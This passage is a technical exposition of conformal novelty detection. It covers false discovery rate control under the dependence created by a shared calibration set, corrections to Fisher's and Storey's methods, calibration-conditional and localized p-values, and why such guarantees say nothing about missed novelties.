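Another family of rules, which includes LORD, starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses part of it on each test and regains some with each flag. These rules require each familiar input's p-value to remain valid given the earlier decisions. Conformal p-values from a fixed calibration set do not meet this condition, because after a run of flags the calibration scores are more likely to be low, which makes another false alarm more likely. Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, address this by adding each input to the calibration set once feedback confirms that it is familiar. The p-values of familiar inputs are then independent, but only if the feedback is immediate and covers every input,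 so a monitor whose reviewers see only the flagged requests would not qualify. Even with full feedback, Lu and colleagues prove control only of the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of flags (counting at least one). Whether the FDR itself stays below α in finite samples remains open.

These rules also struggle when novelties are rare. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, note that anomalies typically make up less than 1 percent of a stream. During a long stretch without flags, the cut-offs shrink towards zero until the rule can no longer detect anything, a failure known as α-death. Rebjock and colleagues keep the cut-off above a fixed minimum by giving older decisions less weight, but their method controls a modified FDR in which past errors gradually count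 for less.

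## Why p-values that share a calibration set are positively dependent

The monitor ranks all 1,000 requests in a batch against the same 999 calibration scores. If those scores happen to be low, every familiar request looks more unusual than it should and tends to get a smaller p-value. If they happen to be high, the p-values tend to be larger. The p-values of familiar requests are therefore positively dependent, even when the requests are unrelated.

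If the calibration set is held fixed, the p-values of independent requests are independent but not exactly valid. For example, an unlucky set might give p ≤ 0.01 to 1.3 percent of familiar requests. Averaged over calibration sets, the p-values are valid but dependent. Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof requires p-values that are both valid and independent, so conformal p-values require a different argument.

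### How strong the dependence is

A familiar request outscores all 999 calibration requests with probability 1/1,000. If one does, the probability that a second does too is 2/1,001, almost twice as high, because the first result is evidence that the calibration scores are low.

*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023) gives the complete joint distribution of the p-values of familiar requests. It follows from the Pólya urn described earlier, but with n + 1 colours, one for each possible p-value. The urn starts with one marble of each colour, and each successive draw gives the p-value of one familiar request. This holds for any detector, as long as the familiar scores are exchangeable and have no ties.

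The urn also gives the correlation. At the second draw it holds n + 2 marbles, one of which is the copy added after the first draw. With probability 1/(n + 2) the draw picks that copy, and the second p-value equals the first. Otherwise, the draw picks one of the original marbles, each equally likely, and the second p-value is independent of the first. For any non-constant function G, therefore,

Cor[G(p₁), G(p₂)] = 1/(n + 2).

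Bates and colleagues proved this result by counting the possible ranks of the two scores. With 999 calibration requests, the correlation is only about 0.001, but a batch contains many pairs. The variance of a sum of G(p) over m₀ familiar requests is 1 + (m₀ − 1)/(n + 2) times what it would be under independence. For the monitor's 950 familiar requests, this factor is 1.95. At the cut-off p ≤ 0.01, the number of false alarms has the same mean as under independence, 9.5, but its standard deviation is 4.3 instead of 3.1.

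False alarms also cluster in fewer batches. *Conformal novelty detection for replicate point patterns with FDR or FWER control* (2025) derives the exact distribution of the smallest p-value in a batch. For the monitor, the chance that at least one familiar request gets the lowest possible p-value is 950/1,949, or 49 percent, because each of the 1,949 familiar scores is equally likely to be the highest and 950 of them are in the batch. With independent p-values, the chance would be 61 percent.

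### Positive dependence and its proof

In 2001, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH keeps the FDR at or below π₀α under positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). To define it, call a set D of possible p-value lists increasing if raising any p-value in a list never takes the list out of D. One example is the set of lists in which at least 900 p-values exceed 0.05. The p-values are PRDS on the inliers if, for every inlier i and every increasing set D,

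P((p₁, …, pₘ) ∈ D | pᵢ = u) never decreases as u grows.

The definition conditions only on the p-value of an inlier, so it allows the novelties to have any distribution.

Correlated data do not automatically satisfy PRDS. According to *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026), PRDS amounts to non-negative correlations for one-sided tests on normal data, but it is much harder to verify for two-sided tests, which reject at both extremes. Dobriban showed in 2026 that the false discovery rate of BH can exceed its target when two-sided normal tests are correlated.

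For conformal p-values, the proof relies on ranks. Pool the n calibration scores with the score of one familiar request i. By exchangeability, request i is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 pooled scores, whatever the pool and the other test scores are. The remaining n scores form the calibration set. Suppose the pooled scores are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and another request j scores 7:

| Score of i | pᵢ | Remaining calibration scores | pⱼ |
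|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/5 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2/5 |
| 8 | 2/5 | 2, 4, 6, 10 | 2/5 |
| 6 | 3/5 | 2, 4, 8, 10 | 3/5 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 2, 6, 8, 10 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 3/5 |

A larger pᵢ means that a smaller score left the pool, so the remaining calibration scores are larger. More of them may then reach the score of request j, and pⱼ stays the same or rises. In general,

pⱼ = Cᵢⱼ + 1/(n + 1) if request i scores below request j, and pⱼ = Cᵢⱼ otherwise,

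where Cᵢⱼ is the number of pooled scores at least as large as the score of j, divided by n + 1.

With the pool and the other test scores fixed, raising pᵢ therefore never lowers another p-value, so it can move the list of p-values into an increasing set D but never out of it. Since pᵢ is independent of the pool and the other test scores, we can average over them, and the probability that the list is in D still never decreases as pᵢ rises. The p-values are therefore PRDS.

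Bates and colleagues proved this positive dependence for independent inliers, and Marandon and colleagues extended the result to exchangeable ones, including cases where the score is learned using the test data. Both proofs assume that no scores tie, but Bates and colleagues also cover ties by breaking them at random. Deng and Fu (2026) point out in *The Randomized BH* that BH compares p-values only with the cut-offs αk/m, so the dependence condition needs to hold only at those values.

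### A direct proof of FDR control

Marandon and colleagues also prove FDR control without the theorem of Benjamini and Yekutieli, using a leave-one-out argument that gives an exact formula. If BH flags a familiar request i, that request adds 1/k̂ to the false discovery proportion, where k̂ is the number of flags. The difficulty is that k̂ depends on pᵢ.

We can remove this dependence by replacing pᵢ with its smallest possible value, 1/(n + 1), and every other pⱼ with Cᵢⱼ. Let Kᵢ be the number of requests BH flags using these modified p-values, or 1 if it flags none. Since Kᵢ depends only on the pool and the other test scores, it is independent of pᵢ.

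If BH flags request i, then k̂ = Kᵢ. The replacement lowers pⱼ only if request j scores higher than request i. In that case pⱼ ≤ pᵢ, so BH has already flagged j, and lowering the p-value of a flagged request does not change the number of flags. The same reasoning in reverse shows that BH flags request i exactly when pᵢ ≤ αKᵢ/m.

Since pᵢ is equally likely to be any multiple of 1/(n + 1) up to 1, the probability that BH flags request i, given Kᵢ, is ⌊α(n + 1)Kᵢ/m⌋/(n + 1). Dividing by Kᵢ and adding up over the familiar requests gives

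FDR = Σ E[ ⌊α(n + 1)Kᵢ/m⌋ / ((n + 1)Kᵢ) ], summed over the inliers i.

Rounding down can only reduce each term, so each is at most α/m, and the sum over the π₀m inliers is at most π₀α. If α(n + 1)/m is a whole number, no rounding is needed, so Kᵢ cancels and the FDR is exactly π₀α.

In the earlier worked example, where α(n + 1)/m = 2, the flagging probability is 2/100 if Kᵢ = 1 and 8/100 if Kᵢ = 4, so dividing by Kᵢ gives 0.02 in both cases. For the monitor at α = 0.1, α(n + 1)/m is also 0.1, which is not an integer, so the exact result does not apply. With 9,999 calibration requests, α(n + 1)/m would be 1, and the FDR would be exactly 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, regardless of how well the detector recognised novelties.

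### Why Storey's correction survives

Storey's correction runs BH at level α/π̂₀, where π̂₀ estimates the share of familiar inputs from the number of p-values above a threshold λ. PRDS alone does not guarantee that this controls the FDR. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 familiar inputs that all share one p-value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These p-values are PRDS, and at α = 0.1 plain BH flags the whole batch with probability 0.1. With Storey's correction at λ = 0.5, no p-value exceeds λ half the time, and π̂₀ then falls to 1/500. BH then runs at level 50 and flags everything, so the FDR is 50 percent.

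Less extreme dependence can also push an error rate above its target. *Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control* (2026) examines a related error rate, the probability that the flag nearest the cut-off is false. In simulations with 64 equally correlated normal test statistics and a target of 0.2, this error rate exceeded the target under strong correlation when Storey's correction used λ = 0.5. Setting λ = 0.2 worked well at every correlation.

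Conformal p-values cannot all move together to this extent. With 999 calibration requests, the share of familiar requests with p-values of at least 0.5 has a standard deviation of only about 1.6 percentage points across calibration sets, so π̂₀ does not drop sharply in a large, mostly familiar batch.

The proof by Marandon and colleagues covers small calibration sets too. Let m₀ be the number of familiar inputs and λ = K/(n + 1) for a whole number K from 2 to n. They first show that the FDR is largest when the novelties have p-values of zero, and bound the contribution of each familiar input by giving it the smallest possible p-value. If A is the number of the other m₀ − 1 familiar inputs with p ≥ λ in this worst case, then

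FDR ≤ α(1 − λ) · m₀ · E[1/(1 + A)].

Let B be the probability, given the pooled scores, that another familiar input has p ≥ λ. Given B, the count A is binomial, and a standard inequality gives E[1/(1 + A) | B] ≤ 1/(m₀B). The shared calibration set makes B vary, and the bound accounts for this by averaging 1/B over its distribution. B has the same distribution as the K-th largest of n + 1 independent uniform numbers, for which E[1/B] = 1/(1 − λ). Substituting these results gives FDR ≤ α.

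Conformal p-values often equal λ exactly, and the count must include those that do. *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* (Gao and Roquain, 2026) gives an example with one calibration input, ten familiar test inputs and λ = 0.5. If the count includes only p-values strictly above λ, the same argument bounds the FDR by about 1.37α instead of α. In the earlier worked example, no p-value equals 0.5, so the choice makes no difference there.

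Gao and Roquain also prove FDR control for an estimator that takes the smallest Storey estimate over many values of λ and multiplies it by a correction factor. They simulated batches of 1,000 inputs, half of them novel, with 1,000 calibration inputs. Plain BH flagged 99.7 inputs on average, and the new method flagged 107.6. A version that counts p-values in an interval, rather than all p-values above λ, flagged 112.6.

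### A method that fails

Fisher's combination test asks whether a batch contains any novelties at all, without identifying them. It can detect many slightly unusual requests even if none stands out. The test computes

T = −2 Σ log pᵢ

over all m requests and rejects the hypothesis that the whole batch is familiar if T is at least χ²(2m; 1 − α), the value that a chi-square variable with 2m degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α. This is valid for independent p-values, for which T has mean 2m and variance 4m.

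With a shared calibration set, the mean stays about the same, but the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + γ, where γ = m/n. Bates and colleagues proved that, as n grows with γ fixed, the false-alarm rate approaches

P(Z ≥ z₁₋α / √(1 + γ)),

where Z is a standard normal variable and z₁₋α is the value it exceeds with probability α. At α = 0.05, z₁₋α is 1.645. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, the limit is P(Z ≥ 0.82), or 20.5 percent. For a batch about as large as the calibration set, as in the monitor's case, it is about 12 percent.

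These rates are averages over calibration sets. With γ = 3, the false-alarm rate exceeds 71.7 percent for the worst tenth of calibration sets. Larger batches make the problem worse because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect slight differences between the calibration sample and the population it came from, and flags them as novelty. As γ grows, the average false-alarm rate approaches 50 percent.

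The correction widens the gap between the mean of T and the critical value. The corrected test rejects if

T ≥ 2m + √(1 + γ) · (χ²(2m; 1 − α) − 2m).

With 1,000 calibration inputs and 3,000 test inputs, the mean of T is 6,000 and the usual critical value at 5 percent is about 6,181. The factor √(1 + γ) is 2, so the corrected critical value is about 6,363. Dividing T by 2 instead would be far too strict, because T would have to reach about 12,363.

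When n is large, the corrected test has a false-alarm rate of α on average over calibration sets. To hold the rate at α for a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, Bates and colleagues replace √(1 + γ) with 1 + √γ · z₁₋δ/z₁₋α. For δ = 0.1, this raises the critical value in the example to about 6,426.

For smaller samples, an operator can find the critical value by simulation, because the joint distribution that Gazin and colleagues derived depends only on n and m. The operator draws n + m random numbers, treats the first n as calibration scores, computes T from the rest and repeats this many times. The critical value is the value that T exceeds in a fraction α of the simulations. This controls the average false-alarm rate if the real scores have no ties.

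### Which procedures tolerate the dependence

BH can also test whether a batch contains any novelties, because at α = 0.05 it flags something in at most 5 percent of batches with no novelties. It remains valid when the p-values share a calibration set, but it needs some small p-values, so it can miss the diffuse evidence that Fisher's test is designed to detect. Storey's correction also remains valid if its count includes p-values equal to λ. The Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence, because it only adds up the error probabilities of the individual tests. Fisher's test must be corrected for the shared calibration set, and Bates and colleagues proved that the same problem affects a broad class of tests that add up a function of the p-values.

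These results apply to split conformal p-values computed from one fixed calibration set, with equal weight on every calibration score. Marandon and colleagues note that full conformal and cross-conformal p-values generally fail to be PRDS. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) leaves open whether p-values from its resampling methods are PRDS, because their calibration scores come from models trained on overlapping data. Weighting the calibration scores to correct for a shift in the data can also make the p-values fail to be PRDS.

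Without PRDS or independence, BH's guarantee does not hold in general, as *Adaptive FDR control under independence and dependence* (2007) explains. Benjamini and Yekutieli's modified procedure works under any dependence but divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For a batch of m = 1,000, this reduces a target of 0.1 to about 0.013.

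## Guarantees on average and guarantees for one calibration set

The bound FDR ≤ π₀α holds on average over calibration sets, batches and all kinds of familiar input. An operator usually collects one calibration set, reuses it for months and acts on the flags in today's batch. The error rate for that calibration set, that batch or one group of users can be well above the average.

### The false-alarm rate of one calibration set

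Suppose the monitor flags every request with p ≤ 0.01, which means every request that scores above the tenth-highest of its 999 calibration scores. This threshold is fixed once the operator has drawn the calibration set. The false-alarm rate is the share of all familiar requests that score above it. If the calibration set happens to contain few unusual requests, the threshold is too low and the rate exceeds 1 percent.

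The exact distribution of this rate follows from a short argument. For each calibration request i, let Uᵢ be the share of the familiar population that outscores it. If the scores are independent and never tie, the Uᵢ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. High scores have small values of U, so the ℓ-th highest calibration score has the ℓ-th smallest value, U₍ℓ₎. At level α, the monitor flags requests that outscore the ℓ-th highest calibration score, where ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋, so its false-alarm rate is U₍ℓ₎. This is at most x exactly when at least ℓ of the n uniform values are at most x:

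P(false-alarm rate ≤ x) = P(Binomial(n, x) ≥ ℓ).

The right-hand side is the distribution function of a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) variable, which has mean ℓ/(n + 1) and variance ℓ(n + 1 − ℓ)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

Across calibration sets, the monitor's false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution, with a mean of 1 percent and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. About 46 percent of calibration sets give a rate above 1 percent, and one in ten gives a rate above 1.4 percent. An operator whose calibration set gives a rate of 1.4 percent can expect about 1,330 false alarms over a hundred batches, instead of 950, and collecting more batches will not lower the rate.

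The standard deviation of the false-alarm rate is about 1/√(nα) times its mean, so halving it takes four times as many calibration inputs. Small values of α are therefore the hardest to calibrate. Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 calibration inputs, a test at α = 0.01 can have a false-alarm rate above 1.5 percent. Under the Beta distribution, this happens for about 3 percent of calibration sets.

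An operator who needs only one fixed cut-off can also use the Beta distribution to choose a stricter one. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, search for a cut-off that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. For the monitor, with α = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this cut-off is p ≤ 0.006. The false-alarm rate then follows Beta(6, 994) and is below 1 percent for about 93 percent of calibration sets, but the average rate falls to 0.6 percent. At α = 0.05, the cut-off would be about 0.020 with 100 calibration inputs, 0.041 with 1,000 and 0.047 with 10,000. Reehorst and Schniter applied the method to image detectors, but they measured detection rates at thresholds set on the test data, so those experiments do not test the guarantee.

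### Adjusting every p-value at once

BH chooses its cut-off from the data, so a limit at one fixed cut-off is not enough. Bates and colleagues instead bound the false-alarm rate at every cut-off simultaneously. They choose numbers b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that

P(U₍₁₎ ≤ b₁, U₍₂₎ ≤ b₂, …, U₍ₙ₎ ≤ bₙ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and replace a p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. A p-value of 1 stays the same.

Suppose the monitor flags requests whose adjusted p-value is at most t, and let k be the largest index with bₖ ≤ t. The monitor then flags requests with original p-values up to k/(n + 1), so its false-alarm rate is U₍ₖ₎. If all n inequalities hold, U₍ₖ₎ ≤ bₖ ≤ t for every t. They all hold with probability at least 1 − δ, so with at least that probability all the adjusted p-values are valid for the operator's calibration set.

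Given the calibration set, the p-values of independent requests are also independent. Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof therefore applies to these calibration-conditional p-values, and Fisher's test needs no further correction. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, BH keeps the FDR given that set at or below α. The proof requires independent scores, but Gazin and colleagues note that a detector that learns from the test inputs gives scores that are only exchangeable.

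The bᵢ depend only on n and δ, so the operator can compute them before seeing any data. Bates and colleagues compare several ways to choose them. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, their formulas give these adjusted p-values:

| Method | Original p ≈ 0.001 | Original p ≈ 0.025 | Original p ≈ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKWM | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.139 |
| Simes | 0.0046 | 0.038 | 0.142 |
| Asymptotic | 0.0040 | 0.040 | 0.128 |

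The DKWM version, named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer, Wolfowitz and Massart, adds the same margin to every p-value:

bᵢ = i/n + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The margin here is 0.039, far too large for the small p-values that matter most. In a batch of 1,000 requests at α = 0.1, BH would have to flag about 400 or none.

The Simes version uses a generalisation of Simes' inequality to keep the smallest bᵢ low. Its first value is b₁ = 1 − δ^(2/n), or 0.0046 in the example. This requires a larger adjustment elsewhere, which does not disappear as n grows. Even with unlimited calibration data, flagging at an adjusted p-value of α is at least as strict as flagging at an original p-value of 0.75α.

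The asymptotic version makes the margin proportional to the standard deviation of U₍ᵢ₎:

bᵢ = i/n + c√(i(n − i))/(n√n),

where c is about 3 in the example. The margin is small at both ends and shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the guarantee is only approximate for finite n.

Bates and colleagues' Monte Carlo version takes the smaller of the Simes value and an asymptotic value. It simulates uniform random numbers to tune the asymptotic part so that all the inequalities hold at the same time with probability 1 − δ. The result behaves like Simes for the smallest p-values and roughly like the asymptotic version for larger ones. It is valid for finite n, and the simulation takes a few seconds for n = 10,000.

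The same numbers give an upper limit on the false-alarm rate at any raw score threshold, which helps operators who do not work with p-values. Suppose 2.5 percent of 1,000 calibration scores lie at or above some threshold. With the Simes version, the operator can be 90 percent confident that the false-alarm rate at that threshold is below 4 percent. The limits hold at all thresholds together, so the operator can plot the whole curve before choosing a threshold.

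### What the adjustment costs

To see how much the choice of calibration set matters, Bates and colleagues simulated 100 practitioners. Each had a separate set of 1,000 training inputs and 1,000 calibration inputs, and screened 100 test sets of 1,000 inputs, of which 10 percent were novelties. Averaging the FDP over one practitioner's test sets estimates the FDR for that practitioner's data. With BH at α = 0.1, standard conformal p-values kept the FDR within its target on average over practitioners, but for fewer than 90 percent of individual practitioners. The adjusted p-values with δ = 0.1 kept it within the target for at least 90 percent of practitioners, but had less power. The Simes and Monte Carlo versions had slightly more power than the asymptotic one.

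Bates and colleagues repeated the comparison on random splits of real datasets, using an isolation forest (a detector that scores inputs by how easily random splits separate them from the rest). They set the FDR target at 0.2 and used Storey's correction. For four of the seven datasets, the change from standard p-values to Monte Carlo-adjusted ones was:

| Dataset | Average FDR | 90th percentile of FDR | Average power |
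|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.196 → 0.163 | 0.228 → 0.198 | 0.981 → 0.980 |
| Credit card | 0.191 → 0.162 | 0.228 → 0.202 | 0.679 → 0.611 |
| Mammography | 0.187 → 0.056 | 0.286 → 0.170 | 0.176 → 0.059 |
| Digits | 0.202 → 0.052 | 0.266 → 0.173 | 0.417 → 0.096 |

With standard p-values, the average FDR was close to the target, but the 90th percentile across splits was 0.23 to 0.29. The adjustment lowered the 90th percentile to about 0.2 or less. It removed almost no power on Shuttle but more than three quarters of the power on Digits. One likely reason is that the adjustment raises the smallest p-values by the largest factor. A detector that finds few novelties depends on those p-values, and each point that is no longer flagged also makes BH's cut-off stricter.

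Pooling evidence can reduce the loss of power from the adjustment. In another experiment, Bates and colleagues used Fisher's test to look for groups of ten inputs that contained novelties. On the credit card data, the adjustment lowered the 90th percentile of the FDR from 0.126 to 0.094, against a target of 0.1, and power fell only from 0.981 to 0.973. On the mammography data, power still fell from 0.599 to 0.334.

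Hennhöfer and colleagues implement the Simes, Monte Carlo and asymptotic adjustments in nonconform, their Python package. In their 2026 tests on the Shuttle data, all three lowered the 90th percentile of the FDR but also the number of anomalies detected. These results agree with the earlier experiments but are weak evidence, because the 90th percentile of 20 trials depends on the two or three worst. The tests also used a bootstrap method, which calibrates with scores from several overlapping models, whereas the proof by Bates and colleagues requires a separate calibration set.

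### Bounding the false discoveries in one batch

A calibration-conditional guarantee still averages over batches, so the FDP in any one batch can be far above α even with a favourable calibration set. To limit the FDP in that batch, the operator needs a bound on the number of false alarms in it.

For a single cut-off fixed in advance, the ranks give such a bound directly. Suppose the monitor flags at p ≤ 0.01 and, at first, that all 1,000 requests in the batch are familiar. More than 16 false alarms would mean that at least 17 requests scored above the tenth-highest calibration score. The top 26 of the 1,999 pooled scores would then include at most nine calibration scores. The probability of this is about 8 percent, roughly the chance of at most nine heads in 26 coin tosses. Replacing some of the familiar requests with novelties cannot increase the number of false alarms, so the operator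 can be at least 90 percent confident that no more than 16 flags are false. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 40 requests at this cut-off, so the bound on the FDP is 16/40, or 40 percent, compared with an actual FDP of 25 percent.

This bound does not apply if the operator tries several cut-offs and keeps the most attractive one. Changing BH's target α after seeing the results causes the same problem. If every request in a batch is familiar and an analyst keeps raising α until BH flags something, the analyst will always end up with a flag. Every flag will be false, so the FDP will be 1 whatever the final α.

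Gazin and colleagues solve this with a bound that holds at all cut-offs together. They use the joint distribution of familiar p-values to find a margin λ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of familiar requests with p ≤ t is at most t + λ for every t. For n = m = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, their formula gives λ ≈ 0.062. The margin is the same at every cut-off, which makes it too wide at small ones. At t = 0.01, the bound allows up to 72 false alarms, so with 40 flags it can't rule out that all of them are false.

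Song, Jin and Candès obtain a closer bound in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* by simulating the p-values instead of using an inequality. Their method has four steps:

1. Simulate the p-values of m familiar requests from random numbers, as in the small-sample correction to Fisher's test. Let F(t) be the share of these p-values that are at most t.
2. Find the largest value of (F(t) − t)/√(t(1 − t)) for t between 0.01 and 0.99.
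3. Repeat this many times and let T be the value that the result exceeds in a fraction δ of the simulations, with a small correction for the finite number of repetitions.
4. Use G(t) = t + T√(t(1 − t)) as the limit on F(t), keeping it constant below t = 0.01.

The margin is narrow where p-values are small, which is also where F(t) varies least. If the monitor flags R(t) requests at cut-off t, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

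FDP(t) ≤ m · G(t)/R(t) for every t at once.

The operator can inspect this whole curve and then choose any cut-off, because the bound already covers all of them.

Song and colleagues tighten the bound in two ways. First, they use the fact that each extra flag adds at most one false alarm. If at most 2 of the first 30 flags are false, and a looser cut-off adds 5 more flags, at most 7 of the 35 are false, even if the formula gives a larger number. Second, they use the large p-values to put an upper limit on the number of familiar requests in the batch, which helps most when novelties are common.

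In simulations with 1,000 calibration inputs and 1,000 test inputs, a tenth of them novel, the bound stayed above the true FDP at every cut-off in 96 of 100 runs, against a target of 90. A related bound for selecting promising drug–target pairs did so in 92 of 100 runs. In the drug data, Song and colleagues also imitated an analyst who starts BH at α = 0.05 and raises α in steps of 0.05 until BH selects at least 5 percent of the candidates. The final α was below the actual FDP, while the simultaneous bound stayed above it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BH because BH limits only the average FDP, even when the target is fixed in advance. The simultaneous bound was also conservative at the analyst's chosen cut-off, because it has to hold at every other cut-off too.

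The probability 1 − δ covers the draw of the calibration set and the batch together. An operator who screens a hundred batches against the same calibration set therefore cannot count on the bound holding in about 90 of them, and with an unlucky set it could fail in most of them. Larger batches don't remove this risk, because as m grows with n fixed, the share of familiar requests that the monitor flags approaches that calibration set's false-alarm rate, which may differ from the nominal rate.

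### Uneven false alarms among familiar inputs

As with the Welsh requests, a monitor can keep its promised overall false-alarm rate and still flag one familiar group far too often. Suppose that it never flags 95 percent of familiar requests but flags a fifth of the remaining 5 percent. The overall rate is

0.95 × 0% + 0.05 × 20% = 1%.

In a batch with 950 familiar requests, about 48 come from the smaller group, and all nine or ten false alarms are among them. Calibration-conditional p-values would not correct this, because they only make the limit on the overall false-alarm rate more reliable.

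The FDR can be just as uneven across groups. If BH flags 100 requests and 10 of them are familiar, the FDP is 10 percent. But if all 10 come from a group that received only 12 flags, 83 percent of the flags in that group are false.

As before, the operator can calibrate separately on each known group, but with smaller calibration sets, each group's false-alarm rate depends more on which requests happen to be in its set. With 99 calibration requests from one group and a cut-off of p ≤ 0.01, that group's false-alarm rate follows a Beta(1, 99) distribution. The mean is 1 percent, but the rate exceeds 2.3 percent for one calibration set in ten. Each group would need about 999 calibration requests of its own to match the precision of the overall monitor.

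### Localized p-values

Many relevant differences between inputs, such as the time of day, do not divide the inputs into a few clear groups. Localized p-values compare each input mainly with calibration inputs that are close to it in a chosen variable. In the bicycle-hire example, a detector would compare the number of rentals at 3:00 mostly with numbers from nearby hours.

One approach is to weight each calibration input by its closeness to the new input, then compute the weighted share of calibration scores that are at least as high as the new input's score. Wu and colleagues point out that this share is not a valid p-value in finite samples. The weights are centred on the new input, so it is not interchangeable with the calibration inputs. An earlier method restores validity by centring the weights on a random point near the new input.

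Wu and colleagues use a second ranking instead. They first measure how extreme each input is for its own surroundings, treating the calibration inputs and the new input the same way. They then rank the new input's result among the calibration results to get an ordinary conformal p-value. A rental count at 3:00 can get a small p-value if it is more extreme for its hour than most calibration counts are for theirs.

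Localization leaves less data for each comparison. If 500 calibration records are spread evenly over the day, only about 21 come from any one hour. Wu and colleagues therefore add the test inputs to the local estimates and give less weight to those that look novel. The resulting p-values need not satisfy PRDS, so BH alone does not guarantee FDR control. For each test input j, their procedure moves j into the calibration set and recomputes the other p-values. It then computes Rⱼ, the number of inputs BH would flag given these p-values and a p-value of zero for j. Input j is eligible for a flag when pⱼ ≤ αRⱼ/m, and a random pruning step decides which eligible inputs to flag. Wu and colleagues prove that this keeps the FDR at or below α if the variable used for localization has the same distribution in the calibration and test data.

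They tested the method at α = 0.2 on bicycle-hire records in which they had artificially raised a tenth of the counts. Using the error of a rental forecast as the score, they obtained these results:

| Method | FDR | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal p-values | 0.145 | 0.258 |
| Earlier localized p-values | 0.238 | 0.393 |
| New localized p-values | 0.158 | 0.573 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the excess FDR of the earlier method to dependence between successive records. The advantage of localization also depends on the score. When the score adjusted for how much rentals vary, the standard method had a power of 0.383, close to the earlier localized method's 0.388, while the new method reached 0.502. The new method also had the most power on house prices, but that test favoured localization because Wu and colleagues defined the novelties as the highest-scoring houses within expensive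 and cheap neighbourhoods separately.

### The limits of validity for each input

Localized p-values can spread false alarms more evenly across inputs, but Wu and colleagues still prove validity only on average over inputs. The false-alarm rate at 3:00 can exceed α if lower rates at other times offset it. Bates and colleagues mention earlier work on how hard it is to make conformal predictions valid for each set of input features, and a simple argument shows why no useful test can guarantee this without further assumptions.

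Suppose a test had a false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent at every exact moment of the day, for every possible pattern of familiar rentals. The test is applied to a count of 900 at exactly 3:07:12 in a city where night-time counts are always low. A second city has identical rentals, except that the count is always 900 in a tiny window around 3:07:12. If one observation in ten million falls in this window, 10,000 familiar observations have at most a 0.1 percent chance of including any from it, so the data from the two cities would almost always look the same.

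In the second city, 900 is the normal count at that moment, so the test can flag it with probability at most 1 percent. In the first city, where the same count is a clear novelty, the test can flag it with probability at most 1.1 percent. Shrinking the window brings this limit as close to 1 percent as desired. A test with such a guarantee would therefore detect novelties no more often than it is allowed to raise false alarms.

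The argument works because the operator never sees enough data from one exact moment. It does not rule out guarantees on the average false-alarm rate within each group, if the groups are large enough to appear in the calibration set. For finer distinctions, the operator has to assume that familiar inputs behave similarly at nearby values. Wu and colleagues make such an assumption to prove that their local estimates become accurate as the amount of data grows.

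## Why the guarantee says nothing about missed novelties

Every guarantee so far limits how often a monitor flags familiar requests, but not how many novelties it misses. No proof could establish a limit on missed novelties from the same assumptions.

### The argument from the proof

The rank proof concerns only the score of a familiar request. The BH proof also involves novelties, because a high-scoring novelty adds to the number of flags and so loosens the cut-off for the rest of the batch. But the FDR is a sum over familiar requests only, and each contributes at most α/m, whatever the novelties' scores are.

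The exchangeability assumption applies only to familiar requests, so the detector may give novelties high scores, low scores or the same scores as familiar inputs. A detector that catches every novelty and one that catches none can both satisfy the assumptions, so the assumptions cannot guarantee that the monitor catches any novelties.

In the earlier example with 9,999 calibration requests and α = 0.1, the FDR is exactly 9.5 percent for both detectors. One detector scores all 50 novelties in each batch above every calibration request, so BH flags them along with about five familiar requests. The other scores them all below every calibration request, so BH flags nothing in 90.5 percent of batches, and in the other 9.5 percent every flag is false.

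### Useless monitors that satisfy the guarantee

A detector that scores requests at random flags novelties no more often than familiar requests, so the rule p ≤ α catches each novelty with probability at most α. At α = 0.01, the monitor catches an average of 0.5 of the 50 novelties in each batch. BH at α = 0.1 catches even fewer. The easiest way for BH to flag anything is for ten test requests to outscore all 999 calibration requests, which happens in about one batch in a thousand.

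A detector can also work well in general but fail on one kind of novelty. A score that depends only on a request's length will catch very long requests, but it cannot separate familiar traffic from novelties with the same distribution of lengths. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, give an example in which each familiar item is a pair of independent, standard normal numbers. The detector uses their exact density and gives higher scores where the density is lower, which is further from the origin. Zhang and colleagues create the novelties by moving each familiar pair onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the origin. A plot of 50 novelties would show an obvious line, but each one has the same score as the familiar pair it came from. Every threshold therefore flags novelties and familiar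 pairs at the same rate.

Novelties can even look more ordinary than familiar inputs. If they score below every calibration input, each gets p = 1 and the monitor never flags them. Image models can come close to this. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) describes several generative models that fail to distinguish unfamiliar images from training images by their estimated probability. Zhang and colleagues trained one such model on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. Its AUROC was 0.097, so a random digit scored as more unusual than a random item of clothing less than 10 percent of the time. Retraining the model to assign low probability to digits raised the AUROC to 1.000. Conformal calibration would have given both versions the same limit on false alarms.

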